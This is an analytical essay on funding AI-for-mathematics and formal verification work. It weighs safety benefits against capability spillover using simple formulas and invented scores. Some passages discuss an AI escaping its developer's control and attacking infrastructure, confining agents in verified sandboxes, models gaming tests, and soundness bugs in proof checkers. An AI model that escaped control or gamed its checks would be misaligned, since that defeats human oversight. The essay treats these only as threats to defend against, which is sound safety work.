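The proof tools vary in their engineering. Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN-SMT* describes a Stanford project with two parts. One connects Lean to SMT solvers, programs that automatically settle many routine logical and arithmetical claims. The other is an agent that explores possible proofs with the search method used in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Isabelle project uses records of how experts work with Isabelle to build assistants for other users. It is worth about $1 million, according to the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*.

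Most of the money appears to go to work on Lean. In *AI for Math fund projects*, a discussion among Lean users, Morrison (2025) found that at least 17 of 29 abstracts mentioned Lean.

Training is harder to sort, because many projects produce training data as well as something else. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* describes its database as better for training AI than the usual pairs of theorems and proofs. The team verifying continuously running programs and Kevin Buzzard's team, which is formalizing research theorems, both expect to produce training data. The guides to Mathlib are written for graduate students and professional mathematicians, but Renaissance Philanthropy's *Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib* also expects them to increase the amount of good Lean code "available for AI model training". So at least four of the eleven projects are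 expected to provide training data. Some of the other 18 are closer to ordinary AI research. For example, the University of Cambridge received a grant for new neural network designs.

None of the eleven projects seems to have AI safety as a stated aim. The closest is the one on continuously running programs, since the same methods could apply to software that controls machines or confines an AI agent.

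### The donors' reasons

Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* states that the fund supports projects that matter to the field but that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive to do". This is a claim about additionality, the share of a result that would not have happened without the funder's money. It does not address whether the results make AI safer.

Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, argues for the spending in more detail in *Proof Positive*. He starts with mistakes in old mathematics. While formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, researchers at Imperial College London found that a missing symbol had invalidated an argument in a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby, on which later work relied. Kalil then turns to practical benefits, such as "hack-proof code", safer self-driving cars and better aviation controls. These benefits concern the safety of ordinary software and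 machines, not AI that might deceive people.

Kalil also considers more capable AI a benefit. When the fund opened, he told Renaissance Philanthropy that combining AI and mathematics could advance "the reasoning capability of AI systems" as well as verified code. He repeated the point when Imperial announced Buzzard's grant. Critics call this capability spillover and see it as a drawback.

### What the grants have produced

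Most of the first projects began in the second half of 2025 and can run for up to two years, so their results are still early. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) describes a working prototype of the undergraduate tutor. A student writes a proof in ordinary English, a language model translates it into Lean, and Lean checks it. The system then uses Lean's response to suggest a next step, so the student gets reliable feedback without learning Lean.

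The mathematician Timothy Gowers leads the database of proofs that explain their ideas. In March 2026 he demonstrated a working prototype of the platform where people will enter such proofs, and called it "very preliminary" (Gowers, 2026). EPFL has released software from its project on translating whole papers. The team working on continuously running programs was still making its dataset in 2026. According to *Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026), the standard method checks every state a program can reach, and the number of states can grow exponentially. The team hopes a trained model can guide the check, but there is not yet enough good data to train it.

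The project on the number theory database has started with definitions of elliptic curves, number fields and modular forms. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Scalable Theorem Proving via Mathematical Databases* contrasts the roughly 100,000 results then in Mathlib with over a billion specific facts in the database. One partner, the University of East Anglia, receives £270,842 for work from July 2025 to September 2027, according to the university's *Scalable theorem proving via mathematical databases*.

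Progress at AI companies has already made some of the reasons for these grants out of date. An Imperial team won its grant partly because even the best models had only modest success at writing Lean code that follows the language's rules, as Renaissance Philanthropy explained when recruiting a student for the project. The strongest models of 2026 rarely have that trouble with textbook theorems. Kalil thought AI capable of original proofs was years away, but it arrived in less than two years.

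Buzzard's dataset has lasted better. Jasutan, in *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, reports that four postgraduates will formalize the statements of hundreds of recent theorems over two years. The project was originally justified by the claim that AI could not get beyond school mathematics, which is no longer true. But statements that experts have written and read are now more useful, because they can be used to check whether an AI system's own translations are faithful. The same is true of the number theory definitions. The fund's second round would do well to favour such projects over new provers, which companies are improving quickly at their own expense. An average first-round grant is only about twice the estimated computing cost of Anthropic's entire Fermat proof.

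### Paying mathematicians to check AI's results

On 15 October 2026, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) links the pledge to mathematicians' anger at the companies.

Nine days earlier OpenAI had released its 722 mathematics papers, and the next day it withdrew three and revised 14 more. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the withdrawals to a single sign error. In one paper, the AI used +1 for a quantity that should have been −1 by the paper's own convention. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not zero, so a theorem that the proof relied on no longer applied. The other two papers used the same construction and failed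 for the same reason. A proof checker would have rejected that step, but OpenAI had formalized only some of the papers.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI is giving $5 million in cash, plus models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes cash, computing and access to Claude. That leaves about $5 million to come from the Simons Foundation, which manages the grants. The money supports mathematicians who test, explain and extend AI's results, through workshops, conferences and similar activities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) also says the money is for evaluating research that AI has produced.

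The $15 million is small for the job. It comes to about $21,000 for each of OpenAI's 719 remaining papers, and more papers will follow. Workshops are also better suited to understanding an important proof than to checking hundreds of formal statements one by one, which is slow work that few people would do at a conference. It helps that the foundation manages the money, since two of the three donors produce the work under review. It would help more if some of the money paid independent experts to publish audits of formal statements, whatever they found.

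### Public money and investors' money

Governments also fund this field, though their spending is harder to total. In 2025 DARPA began a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics to build an AI co-author for pure mathematicians. In September 2025 Carnegie Mellon University opened the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics with money from the US National Science Foundation. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts 2026) describes one of the institute's first events, a week in which mathematicians formalized parts of the theory of partial differential equations in Lean. A year later, AI systems produced Lean proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are part of that theory.

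Investors are spending much more. Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, announced rounds of $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November. Axiom announced $64 million in seed funding the same year. On 29 October 2026, a new company called &Truth announced a $70 million seed round. Ilya Sergey, its co-founder and chief science officer, verified part of the Move language with Claude's help. Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* that the company will build tools that check code in many languages and produce proofs that outsiders can inspect.

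&Truth claims that AI speeds up verification at least a hundredfold, and that its own software adds another factor of 100. The combined factor of 10,000 would cut the 20 person-years of work on seL4 to about four hours. The company gave no benchmark results to support this. It described its unnamed investors as leaders in AI safety and venture capital, so some of them may be investing for safety reasons.

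The table compares the commitments that have a stated size. ARIA's budget is converted at the exchange rate in the University of Cambridge's announcement of its grant.

| Who pays | When | Sum | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Math Fund | 2024 to 2026 | $31.5 million | Tools, datasets, research, teaching |
| Alex Gerko | July 2025 | $10 million | Lean FRO and Mathlib |
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic | October 2026 | $15 million, partly in computing and model access | Mathematicians' work on AI results |
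| ARIA | 2024 to 2027 | £59 million, about $80 million | Safeguarded AI |
| Harmonic's investors | 2025 | $220 million | AI that writes formal proofs |
| Axiom's investors | 2025 | $64 million | AI for mathematics |
| &Truth's investors | October 2026 | $70 million | Software verification |

The philanthropic commitments in the first three rows total $56.5 million. Nearly three quarters of that comes from XTX and Gerko, so most of the philanthropic money would disappear if they lost interest. The three companies raised $354 million in these rounds, about six times the philanthropic total, and that excludes AI developers' own spending on mathematics. ARIA's programme is also larger than the philanthropic total, but only part of it pays for tools that mathematicians would use.

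The companies also fund outside research. In *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, Kohli and Rives (2025) announced that Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm would support work at five research institutions.

### What companies leave unpaid

Companies can raise money for provers because they can sell what the provers do. They also give some results away. OpenAI and Axiom have published large amounts of Lean code, and &Truth plans to release its basic libraries. Open proofs are therefore less scarce than when the AI for Math Fund began. Data that requires human judgement, such as Gowers's explanations of where the ideas in a proof come from, is still rare.

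Maintenance is the clearest funding gap. According to the Simons Foundation, for several years early in Lean's development, the only people adding code were Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, who had joined the project as a master's student. The Sloan Foundation, which helped fund Lean FRO, says universities' usual structures and incentives do not suit this kind of work. Lean FRO is a focused research organization, a type of nonprofit start-up that works on one problem for a few years and then closes. A permanent Lean Foundation is meant to take over.

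That foundation will need a steady income. If each of Lean FRO's 20 engineers costs $250,000 a year, Gerko's $5 million would pay for the team for only one year. The companies that train models with Lean and sell proofs written in it could easily cover this cost, but each would benefit just as much if another paid. Philanthropists can solve this problem by funding the foundation for about ten years or by offering to match what the companies give.

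Mathlib has a similar problem with its reviewers. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to let the library grow and change without overloading its maintainers. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* reports about 300 proposed changes waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The Initiative planned to hire research mathematicians as editors and to answer 90% of submissions within a week by September 2026. The Next Web later reported around 3,000 waiting proposals. That figure probably includes many that were not ready for review, but AI has made proposals easier to submit. Paid editors are one of the few things discussed here that AI companies are unlikely to fund unprompted, because a company can build its own library, as Axiom did, without waiting for Mathlib's reviewers.

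Teaching is cheap by comparison. At the fund's rates, $1 million would pay for 33 to 50 summer placements. Companies compete to hire people who can already read formal statements, but they have little reason to train people who will work elsewhere, perhaps as independent reviewers of the companies' proofs.

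## Does the money help safety more than it speeds up AI?

A grant can pay for work that no company would have done and still make AI more dangerous, if the work speeds up AI more than it protects people. This matters to donors who fund proof tools to reduce the risks from AI, though not to those who only want better mathematics. The balance between these effects differs a lot from one kind of tool to another.

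### The case for paying

The main argument for the money is that people can use checked work from an AI system they don't trust. ARIA wrote in its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Other ways of supervising AI usually depend on a person or another AI noticing what is wrong, or on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. A sound checker doesn't depend on either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor.

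In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about formal methods and AI security, gives an AI-specific reason to fund better protection for infrastructure such as the power grid. A power company has little reason to pay for more protection than ordinary attackers make worthwhile. But an AI system that escaped its developer's control might attack much harder, and a hardened grid would make it more difficult for that system to take over. Someone who takes this possibility seriously therefore has a reason to pay for more protection than the company would. Dougherty calls proving the AI itself correct a nonstarter, and regards verified software as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

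Proof tools also serve research on safety theory, such as Irving's theorem about debate. They gain value as AI improves because a stronger prover lets people demand proofs of harder properties, checked by the same kernel, whereas human reviewers don't get faster at reading. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann contrasts proof tools with AI that finds bugs, which helps attackers and defenders about equally.

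### The case against

Verification tools also provide training data for AI. A supporter of provably safe AI, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, noted as good news that many AI theorem provers train on Lean's library. Publishing a proof lets anyone check it, but it also lets companies train on it. ARIA requires its cybersecurity teams to publish every specification and proof, and each pair is a worked example of the kind that Tan's Dafny experiments lacked. Nobody has measured how much such training improves a large model's other abilities, so neither critics nor defenders can show how large the harm is.

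Critics also say that companies would build the tools anyway, which is the reason ARIA gave for cancelling its machine-learning award.

Most use of the tools has little to do with AI safety, and even ARIA has wider aims. In a 2026 thesis for the programme, Ammann argues that when people cannot check AI, security incidents go unprevented and useful applications go unadopted for lack of trust. Better proof tools would reduce both problems, so they would also help organisations hand more tasks to AI sooner. A donor who wants AI to spread slowly should count some of that faster adoption as harm. If developers who insist on proofs fall behind, as Hatfield-Dodds expects, much of the benefit may go to developers who don't.

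### Dalrymple's "win-win" and Dougherty's doubt

Dalrymple accepted that ARIA's tools would help train stronger models. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, he said that frontier AI companies want hard new tasks for training, and examples such as a verified firewall could be invaluable to them. ARIA would release its toolkit as open source so that the companies could use it to "advance formal reasoning capabilities".

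He called this a win for both sides because models that train with ARIA's tools will be better at proving things with them, which will make the tools more useful once those models are on sale. He added that a trusted kernel is much harder for a model to game than a set of tests.

The feedback loop is plausible, but it shows only that both sides gain. Suppose the tools raise models' skill at proof by g, and that each unit of skill adds s to safety and c to the harm from faster AI. The net gain is then

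(s − c) × g

Dalrymple gives a good reason to think s is above zero. To show that the money helps safety more than it speeds up AI, he would need a reason to think s is larger than c. His point about gaming the kernel doesn't settle this, since a more reliable reward makes training work better whatever people later use the model for.

Dougherty doubts that s is large unless somebody makes it so. In 2025 Dougherty wrote that venture capital for formal methods does not improve AI security by default, and that people would have to apply the new provers to real problems in AI safety and security. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026) describes investors pressing mathematics companies to move into generating software. Dougherty asks whether progress in generating secure programs will reach AI security, and suggests assuming "by default no", partly to challenge readers to prove the assumption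 wrong. The assumption is commercially plausible, because many customers will pay to get software sooner, while only a few organisations need a proof about the sandbox around an AI agent.

In 2026, AI companies chose to prove properties of Signal and 123 open-source libraries, so ordinary software security benefited without a philanthropist choosing the targets. Proofs about the systems that run AI depend more on public money, such as ARIA's funding for Keystone, the project on verified inference.

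Dougherty doesn't object to training models on formal tasks. In the same newsletter, Dougherty warmly endorses a call by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, and Gopal Sarma for tests and training environments that would make the next generation of models especially good at cyber defence. Dalrymple's firewall example fits that description. Dougherty and Dalrymple differ mainly over whether safety benefits follow once the tools exist, as Dalrymple thinks, or only if people keep choosing safety problems to use them on, as Dougherty thinks. Dougherty seems right, and ARIA has acted on the same view since May 2026 by funding work on particular security targets.

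### Whether theory favours safety

Some researchers want to spend heavily on AI-written mathematics about alignment because they think theory helps safety more than it helps capability. Developers can make models more capable by trying many things and keeping what works. Theory has contributed little to deep learning in twenty years, with rare exceptions such as muP, a method for finding good training settings on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. Trial and error is much less useful for safety if a single failure could be irreversible, because a method then has to work the first time.

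They argue that AI is getting better at mathematics faster than at AI research. If so, there will be a period when people's ability to verify things about models improves faster than the models do, and donors should be ready to buy a lot of computing power then.

Sceptics answer that many theoretical results that don't yet improve capability could become useful for it later. Singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study which solutions a network settles on, might lead to better training algorithms. Developers can also use a method that reveals what a model cannot do to decide what to fix.

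Another objection is that a lack of proofs is not the main thing holding safety research back. There are very few precisely stated problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI, and nobody has a systematic way to turn a philosophical or scientific question into such a problem. AI could become superb at proving whatever people give it and remain poor at inventing concepts. Supporters reply that concepts also improve faster when they are easy to test, since a game theorist or moral philosopher could quickly find out what a set of axioms implies.

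The forecast about mathematics has held up well, since AI proved famous open problems in 2026. The claim about timing is shakier because OpenAI's measurements suggest that pretraining progress accelerated the same year. The period in which verification pulls ahead may therefore be short or may never come.

Whether a theorem helps safety more than it speeds up AI also seems to depend on its subject. A better debate protocol does little to make a model more capable, while a theorem about what attention can compute might help anyone who designs networks. Donors should judge theory project by project, and pay people to state problems before paying for the computing to solve them.

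### A small model

The arguments so far fit into one formula. For a grant, let S be the safety gain from the work it pays for, C the harm from any faster AI that results, and A the additionality. The net effect is

N = A × (S − C)

A runs from 0, if the same work would have happened anyway, to 1, if none of it would have. S and C have to be on the same scale, which is the hardest part in practice. A tool that made AI progress 0.1% faster for a year would bring every later development forward by about nine hours. The harm depends on how well people would have used that time, and donors disagree widely about this.

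One hypothetical grant pays for a strong open-source prover, which helps safety somewhat but speeds up AI more (S = 6, C = 9). Another pays experts to review the specifications of software that confines AI agents, which helps safety just as much but speeds up AI far less (S = 6, C = 1). These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Grant (invented numbers) | N if A = 0.1 | N if A = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
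| Open-source prover | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| Specification review | 0.5 | 4.0 |

If the work would have happened anyway, a grant moves from the right-hand column to the left. This makes the prover eight times less harmful and the review eight times less useful. A is never negative, so it cannot change whether a grant is good or harmful. A donor who defends the prover by saying that companies would have built it is admitting that the money achieved little and could have gone to the review instead.

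ARIA's rule of funding work that is unlikely to happen without it is a test of A. A high A magnifies a programme's effect, whether good or bad, so a funder also needs to estimate S and C. Ammann's thesis asks how to reduce the harms of AI-driven research, but only as an open question within one strand of the work.

Defenders of open tools have a better reply, which is that the money may cause more of the safety gain than of the harm. If a is the share of the safety gain due to the grant and b the share of the harm, then

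N = a × S − b × C

Suppose again that S = 6 and C = 9. If AI companies already have private tools as good as the open-source prover, its release hardly helps them, while academics and regulators gain something they could not have built. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, N is 3.6 − 0.9 = 2.7, so the grant that looked harmful is worth making. But if the main users are smaller AI developers who couldn't have built such a tool, and safety researchers already had one, a might be 0.1 and b 0.6, which would make N 0.6 − 5.4 = −4.8. So a donor should find out who lacks such a tool before paying for an open one.

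Dougherty's point belongs inside S. If M is the safety gain when all use of a tool serves safety, and u is the share that actually does, then S = u × M. The grant helps only if

u > C / M

With M = 12 and C = 3, at least a quarter of the tool's use has to serve safety. A verified sandbox for AI agents easily meets that threshold because it has hardly any other use, but a general tool for writing proofs may not.

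### Five kinds of spending

The scores below are invented too, from 0 to 10 for the first £1 million spent on each kind of work. They are rough judgements based on the evidence about each kind, and readers can change them.

| Spending | A | S | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker hardening | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Verified security software | 0.4 | 9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Specification tools | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
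| Formal libraries | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Open training environments | 0.2 | 4 | 6 | −0.4 |

Checker hardening comes first because every other item depends on it and the first fixes are cheap. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse*, a guide for donors, reports that a frontier AI model was used to test several popular verification tools, including Z3, Rocq, Kani, Verus and ACL2, and that confirmed soundness bugs were found in all of them except ACL2. The guide recommends paying bounties for such bugs and listing them in the public catalogue that security engineers use for other vulnerabilities. C is above zero because a sounder checker also gives cleaner rewards in training. A is middling because some AI company staff already report bugs without a grant. The score would fall quickly with more money, since work on a few tools cannot use tens of millions of pounds.

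Verified security software has the highest safety gain, because it can protect model weights and confine agents whatever the AI intends. There is also reason to doubt that someone else will pay for it. *Patching all security-relevant open-source software*, from 2025, puts the cost at roughly $1.9 billion or more. By comparison, Google's payment of $600,000 for open-source fuzzing was notable at the time, and the European Union's Next Generation Internet programme spent roughly €340 million on open-source software between 2018 and 2025. Proofs have become much cheaper since the estimate, but the work would still cost far more than any existing budget for it.

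The score assumes that people install the software. Maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. If verified software reached its users at the same rate, S would drop from 9 to about 1.1, below C, and N would be about −0.4. The donors' guide warns against a version of this mistake, paying a few San Francisco companies to generate verified replacements for popular programs. Much of what those programs must do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and users' habits, so an AI would not know what to specify. Formal verification also competes with cheaper methods. Dougherty's newsletter mentions that the company AISLE found twelve unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods.

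Specification tools address the part of the work that a kernel can't check, but they could also cause more spillover than a better prover. Developers can give a model reliable training rewards only on tasks with checkable results. If a tool made it easy to state exactly what a web browser or a business plan must do, a company could reward a model for producing one, and the spillover would reach well beyond mathematics. Tools that help a person find mistakes in a specification seem safer to fund than tools that generate specifications in bulk, though companies could use either to improve their training tasks.

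Libraries score low because companies now pay for AI to write them quickly, and because AI models train on them. Dougherty doubts that even a general library of computer science would do much for security, since most commercial software draws little on what universities teach. Libraries that several security proofs can share are better to fund, such as reviewed models of common processors, or specifications that hold for many systems, which the donors' guide recommends.

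Open training environments rank last because their purpose is to improve models, companies already build plenty of their own, and the safety gain depends entirely on the tasks. The version Fisher and Sarma want is better because it trains models on defence. If that raised S from 4 to 8, N would go from −0.4 to 0.4. VeriSoftBench, described in Dougherty's newsletter, is a precedent for choosing tasks closer to real security work. It contains 500 proof tasks from 23 software projects, and was made partly because mathematical tasks had shaped too much of what people believed about models' skill in Lean. But a model that learns to prove code safe also learns where code is unsafe, as Claude showed by finding hundreds of bugs while verifying open-source libraries.

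The five options rank in the same order whether every C in the table is doubled or halved. With C doubled, checker hardening would score 3.0, security software 2.0, specification tools 0, libraries −0.6 and training environments −1.6. With C halved, all five would score above zero. People who disagree about the harm of faster AI should therefore still agree on what to fund first, and disagree mainly about libraries and training environments. Donors who welcome faster AI, such as those behind the AI for Math Fund, would set C below zero and fund all five.

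Disagreement about A matters more at the top of the table. If AI companies started paying for independent searches for soundness bugs, checker hardening's A might fall to 0.2 and its score to 1.4, which would rank it below both security software and specification tools.

### Conditions that change the balance

The terms of a grant, as well as its category, affect all three numbers. The most useful term gives the donor control over targets. ARIA's cybersecurity call excludes projects whose main output is tooling, and its staff approve each team's target in every eight-week cycle. On a smaller scale, RAND conceived and funded the project to verify WireGuard code, which Galois and another company, Math, Inc., are carrying out. RAND is paying for a particular use of existing AI provers, which probably adds much less to C than paying to train a better prover.

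Grants can also pay for adoption. ARIA may add money when a project is ready for wide use, and the donors' guide proposes lending formal-methods engineers to companies and cities that apply for help with one of their systems. An engineer working inside a water company, for example, can find out what its software is supposed to do, which whoever writes the specification needs to know.

Staged release makes sense when a grant produces something AI companies lack. A team could first tell maintainers about the bugs it found, then publish the specification and proof, and only later release the failed attempts and training environments, which help outsiders least in checking the claim and may be valuable to a developer. A delay helps only while b is high. If the companies already have equivalent data, withholding it deprives outsiders of it without protecting anyone, so ARIA was right to drop the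 secrecy it had planned for its machine-learning award.

Teams should never leave publishing their specifications to a later stage, since outsiders need them to judge a security claim. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them, so a donor could set aside a tenth of each grant for reviewers whom the donor chooses and the team does not employ. On a typical ARIA award of £3 million, that would be £300,000, enough to pay two or three specialists for a year. Reviewers should see the specification before the proof search starts, when it is still easy to change.

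Few people can do such reviews, so donors also have to train more. *Apr May 2026 AI security via formal methods* (2026) announces a hackathon and a fellowship with 14 mentors. Both include tracks on drawing out and validating specifications and on attacking proof tools. The donors' guide recommends fellowships on several continents, because banks and hospitals in Morocco, India and Mexico run vulnerable software too.

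Training people can also speed up AI. In *AI security via formal methods*, Dougherty worries about helping people into safety work who then take jobs at frontier AI companies, and reports that a career adviser, in hundreds of calls, heard one person call safety the easiest way into AI. A former fellow who verifies a company's sandbox may do more good there than anywhere else, but fellowships that place people with hospitals, utilities or independent reviewers are more likely to produce work that companies would not have paid for.

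The longer a project runs, the less it adds to what AI companies would have done anyway, because the companies keep improving. If they are likely to produce the same result in a year, the second year of a two-year grant would probably pay for something that already exists. Dougherty suggests "microFROs", focused teams that work for about 90 to 200 days and then disband, instead of organisations with a plan for four to seven years. Such teams suit building a single component or searching for soundness bugs, but they are a poor fit for maintenance, because a checker or a reviewed specification needs upkeep for as long as people rely on it. A donor could use short grants to build things and a long commitment to maintain the few that prove useful.
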